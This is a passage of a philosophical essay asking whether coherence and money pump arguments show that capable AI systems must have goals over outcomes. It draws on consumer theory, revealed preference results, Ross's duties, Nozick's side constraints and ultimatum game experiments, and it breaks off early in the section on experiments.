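The **entailment** claim is that no agent could value a resource without having goals over outcomes, just as nobody could be an aunt without a niece or nephew. Premises 2 to 5 are an argument for this claim. A single possible agent that values a resource without having such goals would refute it, even if such agents are rare.

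The numbered argument concludes that a money pump counts against an agent only if the agent has goals over outcomes. AI Impacts makes a weaker claim, that coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and so do not apply to some possible entities. The borrower prefers to keep credits it must return, and its own choices might thwart that preference. AI Impacts' claim therefore supports premise 1 but not the conclusion.

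Premise 1 ties the claim about entailment to the claim about force. If valuing a resource entails having goals over outcomes, the pump can count only against agents that have such goals. But the claim about force might still be true if the entailment fails. For example, if every agent with a non-outcome reason to keep its money refused to trade it for anything, no swindler could pump those agents for it, and every agent that lost money would have goals over outcomes. The borrower that would give up a credit for a better task is a counterexample to both claims, provided that its reason to keep the credit isn't about an outcome.

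Valuing a resource is evidence that an agent has goals over outcomes, though there could be many exceptions. Suppose that half of 100 agents have goals over outcomes, and 90% of those avoid wasting credits. If 30% of the other agents also avoid waste, then 45 of the 60 agents that avoid waste, or 75%, have goals over outcomes. If 80% of the others avoid waste, the figure is 45 out of 85, or about 53%, which is barely above the 50% for all agents.

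Because money is useful for many goals, we have reason to expect agents with goals over outcomes to economise. But as the example shows, this is not enough to infer such goals from economising. We also need to know how often agents without such goals economise, whether out of duty, habit or something else.

### Is the argument circular?

Using a money pump to show that a capable agent must have goals over outcomes is circular if the pump works only against agents with such goals. The argument would have to assume those goals to count the loss of a credit against the agent, so anyone who doubted that the agent had them would also doubt that the loss mattered to it.

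If valuing a resource entails having goals over outcomes, the problem is slightly different. We might discover that an agent values credits by watching the agent or examining how it works, without assuming anything about its goals. We could then legitimately infer that it has goals over outcomes, but we wouldn't need a broker or any trades to do so, so the pump would be redundant. The reasoning becomes circular only if our sole reason for saying that the agent values credits is that it wants something they can buy.

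The argument is not circular if valuing a resource is only evidence of goals over outcomes. An agent's aversion to losing money can make it more likely that the agent has such goals, just as a packed suitcase makes it more likely that its owner is going on a trip. But this conclusion is only probable, and the argument about AI was supposed to show what any capable system must be like.

A defender of money pumps can reply that the charge of circularity misunderstands their purpose, which is to derive consistency from a modest goal. In Robert's case, Yudkowsky assumes that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible. Robert serves that goal badly if he pays a million dollars to save one life but refuses to pay a hundred dollars each to save others. The argument assumes that he cares about lives and concludes that he should spend consistently.

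This reply succeeds as a defence of consistency. Many people who care about saving lives have never compared the prices they pay for it, so they learn something new from the conclusion. But the reply concedes the point about goals over outcomes, because Robert's goal was a premise. The step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals in the world has to derive such goals.

A more ambitious defender might say that a modest goal will grow. An agent with one goal over outcomes and some wasteful dispositions has a reason to remove those dispositions, since the resources they use up could serve the goal. This may be right about dispositions that the agent itself regards as wasteful. It is less plausible about the debtor, which may also want a clean house and could hire a cleaner with the twenty dollars if it let its aunt pay. Relative to that goal, it is wasteful for the debtor to pay the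 neighbour itself, but spending the money on a cleaner would go against its duty, and the money pump argument does not settle whether the goal or the duty should give way.

The goals could also come from training. In response to Shah's critique, Yudkowsky argues that strategies that go round in circles will score poorly in almost any training environment that grades an AI system on later outcomes. He says this is also why most animals behave as if they had ranked desires. On this account, the concern with outcomes comes from the developers' choice of what to grade, and avoiding circles is part of scoring well. Shah also thinks developers are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he regards this as a prediction about developers and their methods, which no theorem about preferences can establish.

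## What do the prices an agent will pay reveal about its goals?

An observer might hope to infer an AI system's goals from what it spends, however it acquired those goals. Economists have studied this problem for decades, because they can often see what people buy and at what prices but not why. They can explain exactly how money gets its value from the things it buys, and they know the conditions under which an observer can infer preferences from purchases.

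### What a budget is worth

Suppose an agent that writes reports buys *x* hours of processing at $1 an hour and *y* hours of database access at $4 an hour. The quality of its reports is *u* = √(*xy*), so it needs some of both. With $100 it could buy 20 hours of each, for a quality of 20. It gets the highest quality by spending $50 on each, which buys 50 hours of processing and 12.5 hours of access, for a quality of √(50 × 12.5) = 25.

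Economists call the best result an agent can get from a budget its *indirect utility*. In the definition given by Wolitzky, in *Consumer Theory*, a set of lectures at MIT, an agent with budget *m* facing prices *p* has indirect utility

V(*p*, *m*) = max *u*(*q*), over all bundles of goods *q* that cost no more than *m*.

For the report writer, V = *m* / (2√(*p*ₓ*p*ᵧ)), where *p*ₓ and *p*ᵧ are the prices of processing and access. At prices of 1 and 4, V is *m*/4, so $100 is worth 25 and $101 is worth 25.25. This gain of 0.25 per dollar is the *marginal value of money*, dV/d*m*. The agent gains about this much whether it spends the next dollar on an hour of processing or a quarter of an hour of access. If one gave more than the other, the agent would already have moved money to it.

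Money appears in V but not in *u*, so the agent cares about dollars, and how it spends them, only for what they buy. The standard consumer model therefore includes the condition that Shah wanted stated explicitly, that the agent has no preferences over how its resources are used.

The figure of 0.25 also depends on the scale we choose. An agent with *u* = *xy* ranks every bundle just as the report writer does and makes the same purchases, but its V is *m*²/16. An extra dollar is worth about 12.5 to it at a budget of $100, and more at higher budgets. We have to offer an agent gambles to learn whether an extra dollar matters more to it when it is rich or when it is poor. An agent that maximises the expected value of √(*xy*) is indifferent between $100 and a fair coin toss between $50 and $150, while one that maximises the expected value of *xy* prefers the toss.

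### From purchases back to preferences

Now suppose an observer knows what an agent would buy at every combination of prices and budget, but doesn't know *u*. *The "Integrability Problem"* (Border, 2003) presents a theorem by Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa on when the observer can recover *u*. The agent must spend its whole budget, and its purchases must change smoothly with prices and not too sharply with income. Now suppose one price rises slightly and the agent receives just enough extra money to afford its old purchases. Roughly, it must not then buy more of the good whose price rose. With the same compensation, a rise in the price of access must also have the same effect on purchases of processing as an equal rise in the price of processing has on purchases of access.

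The recovery works by asking how much money would make up for a change in price. Suppose the observer notices that the report writer always spends half its budget on processing. Let μ be the budget that keeps the agent as well off as before when the price of processing is *p*. A small rise in *p* costs the agent that rise on each hour it buys, and it buys μ/2*p* hours, so

dμ/d*p* = μ/2*p*.

In the solution, μ grows with the square root of *p*. For example, if the price of processing rises from $1 to $4 an hour, the agent needs $200 to do as well as it did with $100.

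The observer can now compare any two situations by converting each into the budget that would be equally good at one reference price. To keep the algebra short, let an hour of access cost one unit of money, and take one unit as the reference price of processing too. A budget of *m* at price *p* is then worth *m*/√*p*. The agent buys *x* = *m*/2*p* and *y* = *m*/2, so *m* = 2*y* and *p* = *y*/*x*. Substituting these gives

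*m*/√*p* = 2*y*/√(*y*/*x*) = 2√(*xy*).

This is the report writer's utility function doubled, and the doubling makes no difference to its choices.

Real observers see only a limited number of choices. For agents that maximise expected utility, the economists Kübler and Polemarchakis gave conditions in 2017 under which estimates approach the agent's true preferences as observations accumulate. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) studies the problem for choices between pairs of options, and relies on an assumption about which kinds of preferences the agent might have. More data can therefore show which preferences of a given kind an agent has, but the observer must choose beforehand which kinds to consider.

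### Two agents with the same value for money

The theorem requires purchases at many different prices. The value an agent places on money at a single set of prices reveals much less about its goals. For example, suppose a second agent wants only processing, with *u* = *x*/4. At $1 an hour it spends everything on processing, so its V is also *m*/4. The table compares what $100 is worth to each agent.

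| Price of processing | Price of access | Value to the report writer | Value to the agent that wants only processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 | 25 | 25 |
| $4 | $4 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| $1 | $1 | 50 | 25 |

At the original prices, the two agents value every sum of money equally. Each loses one unit of utility if a broker pumps $4 out of it, and each accepts the same gambles over money. Someone who watched only how they react to losing money could not tell them apart. Their purchases would reveal the difference, as would a change in prices. Since utility scales are arbitrary, an agent with *u* = *x* would also make the same choices about money, so the match doesn't depend on the factor of a quarter.

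The difference hardly matters for Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will acquire resources, because both agents want more money, but it matters a great deal for predicting what they will do with it. If we assume that an agent values money only instrumentally, we can infer from its aversion to waste that it wants something money can buy, but many different goals would produce the same aversion.

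### Agents that have enough

V does not have to keep rising with the budget. Wolitzky's result that more money is always strictly better assumes *local non-satiation*, which means that for any bundle, the agent would prefer some slightly different one. Suppose a third agent has only one report to finish, for which it needs 20 hours of processing and 5 hours of access, and has no use for more. At $1 and $4 an hour these cost $40, and dV/d*m* is zero above that. If this agent has $100, a swindler can take $60 from it a cent at a time without making it worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson's charge of irrationality would apply only to losses beyond the first $60.

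This depends on the agent being sure of its prices. If the price of access might rise to $16 an hour, the report could cost the full $100, so the agent has a reason to protect the spare $60.

An agent can have enough of one good and still want more money. One of Border's examples is an agent that buys 10 − 5*p* units of a good at price *p*, however rich it is. At a price of $1 it buys 5 units, and if the good were free it would want no more than 10. It spends the rest of its money on a second good, of which it always wants more, so its marginal value of money is the same at any budget. This is a problem for proposals to give AI systems diminishing returns to resources, since a system that has enough of everything it can buy except one good still has a use for every extra dollar.

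### Goods that are acts

So far the goods have been hours of processing and access, but the mathematics works for anything an agent can buy in varying amounts. Wolitzky quotes the economist Gérard Debreu, who defined a commodity by its physical properties and the date and place at which it is available. Wolitzky adds that, in practice, the context suggests which goods to list.

The choice of what to record matters for an agent that believes it must pay its own debts. Suppose it divides its money between repaying its neighbour and having its house cleaned. As long as nobody else offers to pay the debt, the neighbour receives exactly as many dollars as the agent pays. An observer who records the dollars received might infer a utility function over states of the neighbour's bank account, while one who records the dollars paid might infer a utility function over the agent's own acts. The two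 functions have the same formula and fit the purchases equally well.

When the aunt offers to pay, the first observer predicts that the agent will accept and spend more on cleaning, while the second predicts that it will refuse. If it refuses, the first observer can repair the model by listing money paid by the agent and money paid by others as separate goods, but the list then includes acts. Recovering *u* therefore can't show that an agent's chain of means ends in outcomes, because the observer decides whether the goods are outcomes or acts before calculating *u*.

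### The price of a life

Robert, a hospital administrator, faces a similar calculation, with lives in place of reports. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues that either Robert's choices fit a single price per life, or he could save more lives with the same money. Suppose he buys a liver transplant for $1,000,000 and turns down ten dialysis machines that cost the same in total. If each machine saves three people, buying the machines instead would save thirty people rather than one.

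Once Robert has made every improvement of this kind, some price separates the options he takes from those he refuses. If that price is $500,000 per life, he has taken every option that saves a life for less and refused every option that costs more. In the notation used for the report writer, V is the greatest number of lives Robert can save with his budget, and dV/d*m* is one life per $500,000.

This rule is less exact when the options are large. If Robert has $4 million left, he can't afford a $5 million programme that would save 15 people, and may have to settle for a $4 million programme that saves 8. He also need not have any price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and refuses everything above $600,000, and nothing on offer falls in between, then a price of $510,000 describes his behaviour as well as a price of $590,000.

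All this assumes that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible. He might instead think a ten-year-old's life is worth five times a seventy-year-old's, and move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. Six fewer people survive, but by his own standards he has wasted nothing. He can still be inconsistent, though. If he later gives up one child to save two old people, and another child to save three, he has lost three old people overall and saved no extra children. That is a loss by any standard that gives old people's lives some value. Even this conclusion assumes that he cares about people in both groups.

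A dispute over American safety rules shows how judgments about wasteful spending depend on the assumed goal. Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 life-saving measures and estimated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by distributing the same money differently. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objected that the government had never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the comparison, so much of the money they proposed to move was probably not being spent. Tengs replied that some measures might have been partly in place without any rule requiring them. Heinzerling also objected that the comparison counted only the prevention of deaths, while environmental rules also prevent non-fatal illnesses and protect ecosystems. Even if every figure were right, a rule that costs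 more per life saved may be wasteful or may provide these other benefits as well.

Some organisations deliberately pay different prices for the same benefit. NICE, which assesses whether medicines are good value for England's health service, measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. Its standard threshold from April 2026 is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. For ultra-rare diseases, it accepts £100,000 to £300,000, because it is hard to develop and test medicines for so few patients. The £300,000 that buys one QALY for such a patient could buy ten at £30,000 each. NICE's published reasons suggest that it has aims besides maximising QALYs. An observer who assumed that NICE wanted only to maximise QALYs would conclude that it was wasting nine of them.

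### Keeping options open

Agents often hold on to money before they know what they will buy with it. An observer then has no purchases to work from, but can still see that the agent likes having more options. A budget is a kind of menu, since $100 buys everything that $50 does and more. The best-known formal treatment of such preferences is the economist David Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979).

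Suppose the agent that annotates images, balances accounts or catalogues books must decide today which of these tasks will be open to it tomorrow. If it knew it would want to annotate images, a menu offering only that task would be as good as one that also offered balancing accounts. If it strictly prefers having both options to having either one alone, a natural explanation is that it doesn't yet know which it will want.

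Kreps's theorem covers menus drawn from a finite set of options, and it has three conditions. The agent must be able to rank all the menus without circles or gaps. It must never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it. And if adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them after the menu has grown in other ways must bring none either. An agent that meets these conditions ranks menus as if it had several possible tastes for tomorrow and would pick its favourite item once it learned which taste it had. In the version given by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, the value of a menu *M* is

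V(*M*) = Σₛ max U(*b*, *s*), taking the best item *b* in *M* for each taste *s*,

where U(*b*, *s*) is the utility of item *b* to an agent with taste *s*.

The second condition excludes agents that would rather have fewer options. Dekel and colleagues mention temptation as one reason for this preference. A gambler who leaves his bank card at home to avoid temptation, for example, does not think it better to have more money in his pocket.

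Even when an agent meets all the conditions, the tastes in the formula may not be the ones it has. Dekel and colleagues describe an agent that simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. In the example of the three tasks, two quite different sets of tastes fit this agent's choices.

| Possible taste tomorrow | Annotating | Balancing | Cataloguing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
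| First set, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First set, taste 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second set, taste 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second set, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second set, taste 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the first set, the formula gives any single task a value of 4, any pair 5, and all three 6. With the second set, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Longer menus rank above shorter ones with both sets, but the sets have no taste in common, because every taste in the first involves indifference between two tasks and none in the second does.

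Dekel and colleagues narrow the possibilities by putting lotteries on the menus. For example, a menu might offer two options, annotating and a coin toss between balancing and cataloguing. Adding a coin toss between annotating and balancing leaves the menu's value at 5 under the first set of tastes, but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second. An agent's response to the extra option would therefore rule out at least one of the two sets. More generally, choices among menus of lotteries determine a single set of tastes, provided that each taste obeys expected utility theory.

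But a single set of tastes that fits an agent's choices still only describes those choices. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether the agent foresees the tastes in their formula. For example, a program that counts the items on each menu and picks the longest menu meets all of Kreps's conditions, so we can represent it as uncertain whether it will want to annotate, balance or catalogue tomorrow. If it then picked a task at random, or never picked one, nothing in the program would correspond to wanting any of them. Saying that an agent can be represented as having these goals is weaker than saying it has them, because the first requires only that a formula match the agent's choices, while the second is a claim about what produces them.

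An agent's later choices can provide better evidence of its goals than the price alone. Ahn and Sarver (2013) study an agent's choice of a menu together with its later choices from that menu, and work out when both imply the same tastes. If an agent pays to keep balancing available but then annotates every day, the tastes that explained its payment don't explain what it does. If its payment and later choices imply the same tastes, it is more plausible that the agent anticipated its own choices.

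Even a perfect match would not show that those choices are about outcomes, because the items on a menu can be actions. Suppose one agent keeps $20 because it may want a pizza tomorrow. Another keeps $20 because it may discover that it owes a neighbour money, and it believes it would then have a duty to repay the debt itself. Both prefer having the $20 to not having it, and both later spend it as they expected. Kreps's formula represents both the first agent's appetite and the second agent's duty as tastes that the agent may turn out to have.

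## Can an agent need a resource for reasons that are not about outcomes?

An agent might save $20 in case it discovers that it owes a neighbour money. It saves so that it will have the money if the neighbour asks, and it wants the money then so that it can pay. The main reply to the claim that every such chain of means ends in an outcome is that this one ends in an act, paying the debt. The agent must pay because it borrowed, and a description of who holds what afterwards doesn't record who borrowed or who paid.

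The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic defence of such reasons in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He observed that an ordinary person who keeps a promise out of duty thinks more about the past than about the future, and that usually his whole reason is that he promised. Ross held that other relations between people also create duties, such as those of debtor to creditor, child to parent and friend to friend. He complained that theories on which we should simply produce as much good as possible treat other people only as possible beneficiaries.

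To support this, Ross compared the outcomes of keeping and breaking a promise. Suppose keeping it would bring 1,000 units of good to the person it was made to, and breaking it would bring 1,001 to someone else. Few people think one extra unit releases them from the promise. A utilitarian can answer that the totals are incomplete, because keeping promises strengthens trust and breaking them weakens it. If each effect is worth 5 units, keeping the promise produces 1,005 and breaking it 996. But if we raise the other person's benefit to 1,011, breaking the promise produces 1,006, one unit more than keeping it, and the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has promised the other something. Keeping the promise can't affect anyone else's trust, yet he thought the duty remained.

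The entailment claim was that no agent could value a resource without having goals over outcomes. An agent that valued one for Ross's reasons would refute that claim, even if the reasons were bad. A utilitarian could object that these examples only show how badly people think about promises, but that objection matters less here than it would in a dispute about ethics.

Ross thought that other duties could outweigh a promise. He would miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident, because the duty to relieve distress would then be weightier. He called such duties *prima facie*, meaning that one should follow each unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. This flexibility matters because a money pump works only on an agent that will give up some of what it is keeping.

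### One breach to prevent two

One test of whether an agent is concerned with outcomes is whether it would break its own rule once if that caused two other agents to keep theirs. Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* uses a case like this. Abbey, Bertha and Carla have each made an equally serious promise to a different person. Abbey can prevent Bertha and Carla from breaking their promises only by breaking hers. She should break it if she wants as few broken promises as possible, but she will refuse if she believes that she must keep her own promises.

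A refusal doesn't settle whether an agent's reasons are about outcomes, because Mill's miser would also refuse to give up a coin so that two other misers could keep theirs. His goal concerns only the coins in his own chest. We also need to know whether the agent would be content if the same result came about without its involvement. The miser is happy to inherit coins, but the debtor is not satisfied when its aunt pays the debt.

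Abbey's rule resembles what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a *side constraint*, a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that people's rights are side constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates his view with a person A who can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. A may not kill B, even though W would then break the constraint three times.

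Side constraints are stricter than Abbey's refusal requires. Portmore points out that they also forbid breaking a promise now to avoid breaking several of one's own later. He finds this implausible, because he thinks someone who has promised to help a friend move may break that promise if doing so prevents them from breaking five similar promises in future, or prevents a thousand other people from breaking theirs. He explains Abbey's refusal by saying she has two goals, to break as few promises as possible herself and to reduce the number everyone breaks, and that the first has more weight.

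Portmore and Nozick disagree about how strict the rule is and what explains it, but both can accept that a chain of means ends in an act. Portmore uses "end" broadly enough to cover the case of a person who runs "merely with the aim of running".

### Five reasons for keeping a resource

Debts are only one example. The agents in this table keep money or time for five different reasons.

| What the agent keeps | Does it prefer more to less? | Would a pump trouble it? | Why does it mind? |
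|---|---|---|---|
| Money to repay its own debt | Until it has enough for its debts | If it might fall short | It must pay what it borrowed |
| Money it manages for a child | Yes, in the child's fund | From the first unit | It has a duty not to waste the money |
| Money it rightfully owns | Not necessarily | Not if it freely agreed to the trades | Others need its consent to take the money |
| Money it saves by a rule of thrift | Only in that it objects to waste | Yes, whatever the amount | Paying for nothing breaks the rule |
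| Time to play the viola | Until it has enough time to play | If the delay cuts into the playing | It values playing for its own sake |

The debtor is less vulnerable to money pumps than it may seem. If it owes 30 units and has 100, its duty gives it no reason to mind losing the first 70. If it also refuses to give up the remaining 30, a pump can't stop it from paying its debt. But a pump could harm a debtor that expects further debts of unknown size, because each unit it loses makes it slightly less likely to be able to pay them. A pump could also harm a debtor that considers it a small wrong to pay the last unit a week late, but would do so for the sake of a much better task. Neither of these two debtors would default to make two others pay.

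A trustee managing 100 units of money for a child minds losing any of them. It should not spend the child's money to get a more pleasant task for itself, but it does have to spend some on the child's behalf. Suppose it has circular preferences among three savings accounts and pays a fee to switch. A broker could exploit these preferences by moving the money through the accounts and back to the first, leaving it a unit short, and the trustee would have failed in its duty.

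This trustee would not squander the child's money to stop two other trustees from squandering the money they manage. But it might refuse only because it wants this particular child to have a large balance, which is a goal over an outcome. To distinguish that goal from a duty not to waste the money, suppose a rich relative secretly replaces whatever goes missing. A trustee that cared only about the balance could stop being careful once it found out, while one with the duty would still have to be careful.

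The **owner** has a different complaint. Nozick says the core of a property right is the right to decide what happens to the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes claims protected by a liability rule, which lets others take something if they fully compensate the owner, from claims protected by a property rule, which requires the owner's consent. If a stranger takes $20 from an owner's wallet and leaves $25, the owner has gained money, so an objection to the swap can't be about having less of it.

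Ownership does little to explain what is wrong with a money pump, because the owner consents to every trade and a broker who hides nothing violates no right. If ownership were the owner's only reason to want the money, the broker could take all of it this way and the owner would have no complaint. The owner's rule about property concerns taking without consent, and if the owner regards that rule as a side constraint, it will not steal once to prevent two thefts.

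Thrift can be a policy for getting richer or a rule that someone keeps for its own sake. In his lecture *How to Do Things with Principles*, Nozick similarly asks whether principles in general restrain self-interest or advance it. He notes that a principle groups actions so that we treat them alike. A person who refuses all small luxuries may save more than one who considers each separately. If she refuses them for that reason, she has a goal about her savings, and would make an exception whenever she was sure it would leave her richer.

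Another person may think that wasting money is beneath her. She would not waste $10 to stop two friends from wasting theirs. She need not want to be rich, and could give away all her savings, or lose them in a fire, without being wasteful. But a money pump would trouble her even if she had more money than she could ever use, because paying for something she could have kept for free is clearly wasteful. Her rule depends on her having other purposes, since spending is wasteful only if it exceeds what those purposes require. But those purposes could be actions, such as repaying her debts, so thrift doesn't by itself require her to value an outcome.

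The **violist** wants free hours to play, and a broker who makes her wait through pointless swaps uses up those hours. She would not normally give up her evening so that two strangers could play, so she isn't trying to increase the amount of music in the world. But she would probably skip tonight's practice to gain two evenings next week. Although she wants an activity and not a state of the world, she pursues her own playing much as other people pursue outcomes, which makes her a weaker example than the debtor.

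Needing time for a friend is closer to needing time for a duty. In *Value and Friendship* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka discusses T. M. Scanlon's view that valuing friendship mainly means being a good friend, which includes being loyal and spending time together. Scanlon observes that betraying one friend to gain several others would be a strange way to show that one values friendship. Hurka defends a view that gives outcomes a larger role. Still, someone who keeps Saturday free for an old friend, and would not cancel even to make two new ones, has a reason to guard her time other than increasing the number of her friendships.

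### The charge of paradox

If having a rule like Abbey's is irrational, a defender of the argument about AI could say that capable systems will lose such rules along with their other faults. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, finds these rules at least apparently paradoxical, because if broken promises are objectionable, it is hard to see how an act that leaves fewer of them could be wrong.

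Scheffler traces the puzzle to a principle he calls maximizing rationality. Under this principle, someone who considers a goal desirable should, other things being equal, choose the option that is certain to achieve it better. People who reject utilitarianism rely on this principle too, for example when they choose the faster of two trains. Scheffler thinks this explains why the puzzle bothers them.

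The philosopher Philippa Foot had tried to dissolve it by questioning the idea of a better state of affairs. She thought the idea makes sense when we act out of benevolence, as when rescuers can save either a large group or a small one. But justice limits what we may do out of benevolence. Foot argued that where justice forbids an act, we can't meaningfully ask whether the act and its results would together make a better state of affairs.

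Scheffler disagreed for three reasons. First, people seem to understand what it means for a violation of someone's rights to produce better results, since many moral dilemmas take this form. Second, the puzzle remains without any talk of better states of affairs, because we can count broken promises instead. Third, if utilitarians were talking nonsense, it would be hard to explain why Foot herself found their view haunting. The second reason seems the most damaging, since Abbey can count broken promises whatever she thinks about states of affairs.

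Nozick can reply without denying that some states of affairs are better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the charge of paradox assumes that acts are wrong because of their bad results, and that bad results for different people add up to a total. Nozick rejects both. He argues that each person has only one life, and that sacrificing someone for the sake of others merely uses that person. The encyclopedia describes this as suggestive but not a compelling case for side constraints. *Constraints, you, and your victims* (Steuwer, 2023) also appeals to a relation, in this case between an agent and the people it would wrong. This fits debts well, because a debtor has borrowed from its own creditor and has no such relation to anyone else's.

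Other philosophers still treat the agent as a maximizer but change what she maximizes. Portmore gives Abbey a goal about her own promises, and Hammerton argues that if there are constraints of this kind, they are maximizing rules, which consequentialism explains best. Scheffler anticipated the suggestion that each person might have only the goal of not breaking the rule themselves. He answered that defenders of such rules usually think it would be better if nobody broke them, and that otherwise they could hardly explain why people should keep the rules against their own interests. By contrast, he saw nothing paradoxical about egoists, who pursue their own advantage without claiming that everyone's advantage matters.

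Scheffler's answer applies to people who think their rule belongs to a morality for everyone. A debtor can refuse to default without having a view on other people's defaults. Refusing then defeats none of its goals, so its position is as coherent as the egoist's. Bruns (2021) argues in *The Paradox of Deontology* that earlier attempts to solve the paradox failed to distinguish clearly between two puzzles, one of which he calls the rationality paradox. The question of whether this debtor's preferences are faulty is only about rationality.

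The charge is stronger against a debtor that does regard all defaults as bad. Even then, Scheffler does not conclude that such rules are indefensible. He allows that rationality may involve more than maximizing, and that a defence might show where maximizing stops applying. Scheffler is the puzzle's main author and he left it open, so it would be premature to predict that it will lead every capable agent to give up its side constraints.

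### A debtor with 100 units

A rule like this can produce orderly preferences. For example, an agent might have 100 units and owe 30, due today. Two strangers each owe 50 to a lender who will settle their accounts only together. The agent can repay its own creditor and have 70 units left, default and use all 100 to repay the strangers' debts, or repay nobody. It also expects to owe other people unknown amounts later and believes that it must repay those debts itself too, so it prefers to have more units left after any given act.

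The pair (*a*, *h*) means that the agent does *a* and has *h* units left. The agent ranks these pairs by score. The score is 300 + *h* if it repays its own creditor, 200 + *h* if it repays the strangers' debts, and *h* if it repays nobody. The table also shows what happens if a broker takes a unit first.

| Act | Units left | Debts repaid today | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays its own creditor | 70 | 1 | 370 |
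| Repays its own creditor, after losing a unit | 69 | 1 | 369 |
| Repays the strangers' debts | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| Repays nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Repays nobody, after losing a unit | 99 | 0 | 99 |

So its ranking is

(own, 70) ≻ (own, 69) ≻ (strangers, 0) ≻ (nobody, 100) ≻ (nobody, 99).

This ranking can't contain a cycle, because each pair has one score and the agent always prefers the pair with the higher score. The particular numbers don't matter as long as they put the pairs in the same order.

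The agent ranks repaying one debt above repaying two, so it is not trying to get as many debts repaid as possible. It is also not simply trying to default as rarely as it can, because it repays today's creditor even though keeping all 100 units might allow it to repay two later debts that it will otherwise be unable to pay. In this respect it follows Nozick's stricter kind of rule.

Yet the agent still guards its money. Suppose it also has circular preferences over annotating images, balancing accounts and cataloguing books, and meets the broker who makes three offers. If it would spend one unit on a better task, it pays at the first offer and ends up with the task it started with. It then repays its creditor with 69 units left, which it ranks below the 70 it could have had. Under Gustafsson's principles, the money pump counts against this agent, even though it wants the unit because it must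 repay whatever it comes to owe.

An agent with a strict rule against default could still spend the unit, even though having one unit less makes a later default slightly more likely, because a strict rule can allow for risk. Portmore describes a side constraint, of a type he takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, that permits a 50% risk of killing an innocent bystander only if the act saves at least 500 lives. Similarly, a debtor could refuse ever to default on a debt it can pay but accept a small risk of being unable to pay a future one.

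An agent that wanted as many debts repaid today as possible would guard its money even more carefully. It would use all 100 units for the strangers, so if the broker took one first, it could repay only one debt instead of two. Someone who saw only that both agents avoid wasting units would have to offer them the chance to default to help the strangers before being able to tell them apart.

The ranking also doesn't determine what the debtor hopes for. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), by Richard Chappell, compares the possible outcomes for a protagonist who could prevent five murders by committing one. Perhaps our debtor would be relieved if a banking error sent its 100 units to the strangers' lender, in which case its wishes might not fit its rule. But preferences in money pump arguments are dispositions to choose, and the debtor's choices are settled.

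### The creditor has to end up with the money

An opponent can object that a debt is repaid only when the creditor receives the money, so the debtor must want the world to be a certain way after all. Ross's own account of duty supports this objection. In his example, a man who has promised to return a book to a friend does his duty if the book arrives, even if he packed it carelessly. If a dishonest postman steals it, the man has not done his duty, however carefully he packed it, and must send another copy.

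Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, compares three accounts of what someone who has promised to return a book to a friend by Friday must do. On Ross's original account, they must actually return it. On the account he later adopted, they must aim at the friend's receiving it. Zimmerman himself thinks they must do whatever is most likely to result in the friend's receiving it. The accounts disagree about the careful packer whose parcel goes missing, but all three include the friend's having the book, so switching from one to another doesn't answer the objection.

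The objection is right that a debtor must attend to results. It has reason to choose a reliable bank, check that the payment has arrived, and perhaps keep a few units in reserve in case it has to pay again. The trustee must also care how much is in the child's account. If "having a goal over an outcome" means only that some state of the world matters to what the agent is doing, these agents have such goals.

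But the debtor needs more than for the creditor to have the money. Suppose its aunt pays the creditor 30 units, and the debtor then drops 30 units in the street, where the aunt happens to find them. Everyone has as much money as if the debtor had paid, but the debtor hasn't paid. Ross makes a similar point about the book. He says the act is right because it fulfills a promise, and not because of any further good it produces. The debtor must bring about a certain state of the world as part of paying, but it cares about the act of paying. An opponent could still count the act as part of the outcome, but this would abandon the narrow sense of "outcome" that the prediction about goals in the world relies on.

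The objection also applies to some of the other cases better than others. Nothing needs to remain after the violist stops playing. The thrifty person can follow her rule and still end the day with no money, and the owner still has a complaint about the $20 even though the stranger left $25.

Even where the debtor's reason involves an outcome, that outcome is only that one creditor receives 30 units by the end of the day. The debtor has no reason to arrange repayments between other people, and once it has paid, that debt gives it no further use for money. By contrast, an agent that wanted debts in general to be repaid could find a use for almost any sum. The debtor expects later debts, so it has a reason to save more, but only for its own debts, and it can limit those by borrowing less. An agent that wanted to repay as many debts as possible would instead take out loans it didn't need, just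 to pay them back.

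## What do experiments show about why people give up money?

Like the invented debtor with 100 units, real people value money and sometimes turn it down, and economists have measured when they do. The most useful experiments for this question keep the final payments the same and change only how they come about. An agent that ranks its options purely by outcomes in the narrow sense should make the same choice in every version.

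### Turning down two out of ten

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the agreed share, but if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, report that the great majority of offers in almost every study lie between 40% and 50% of the sum, and that responders often reject low offers. A responder who cared only about her own money would instead accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

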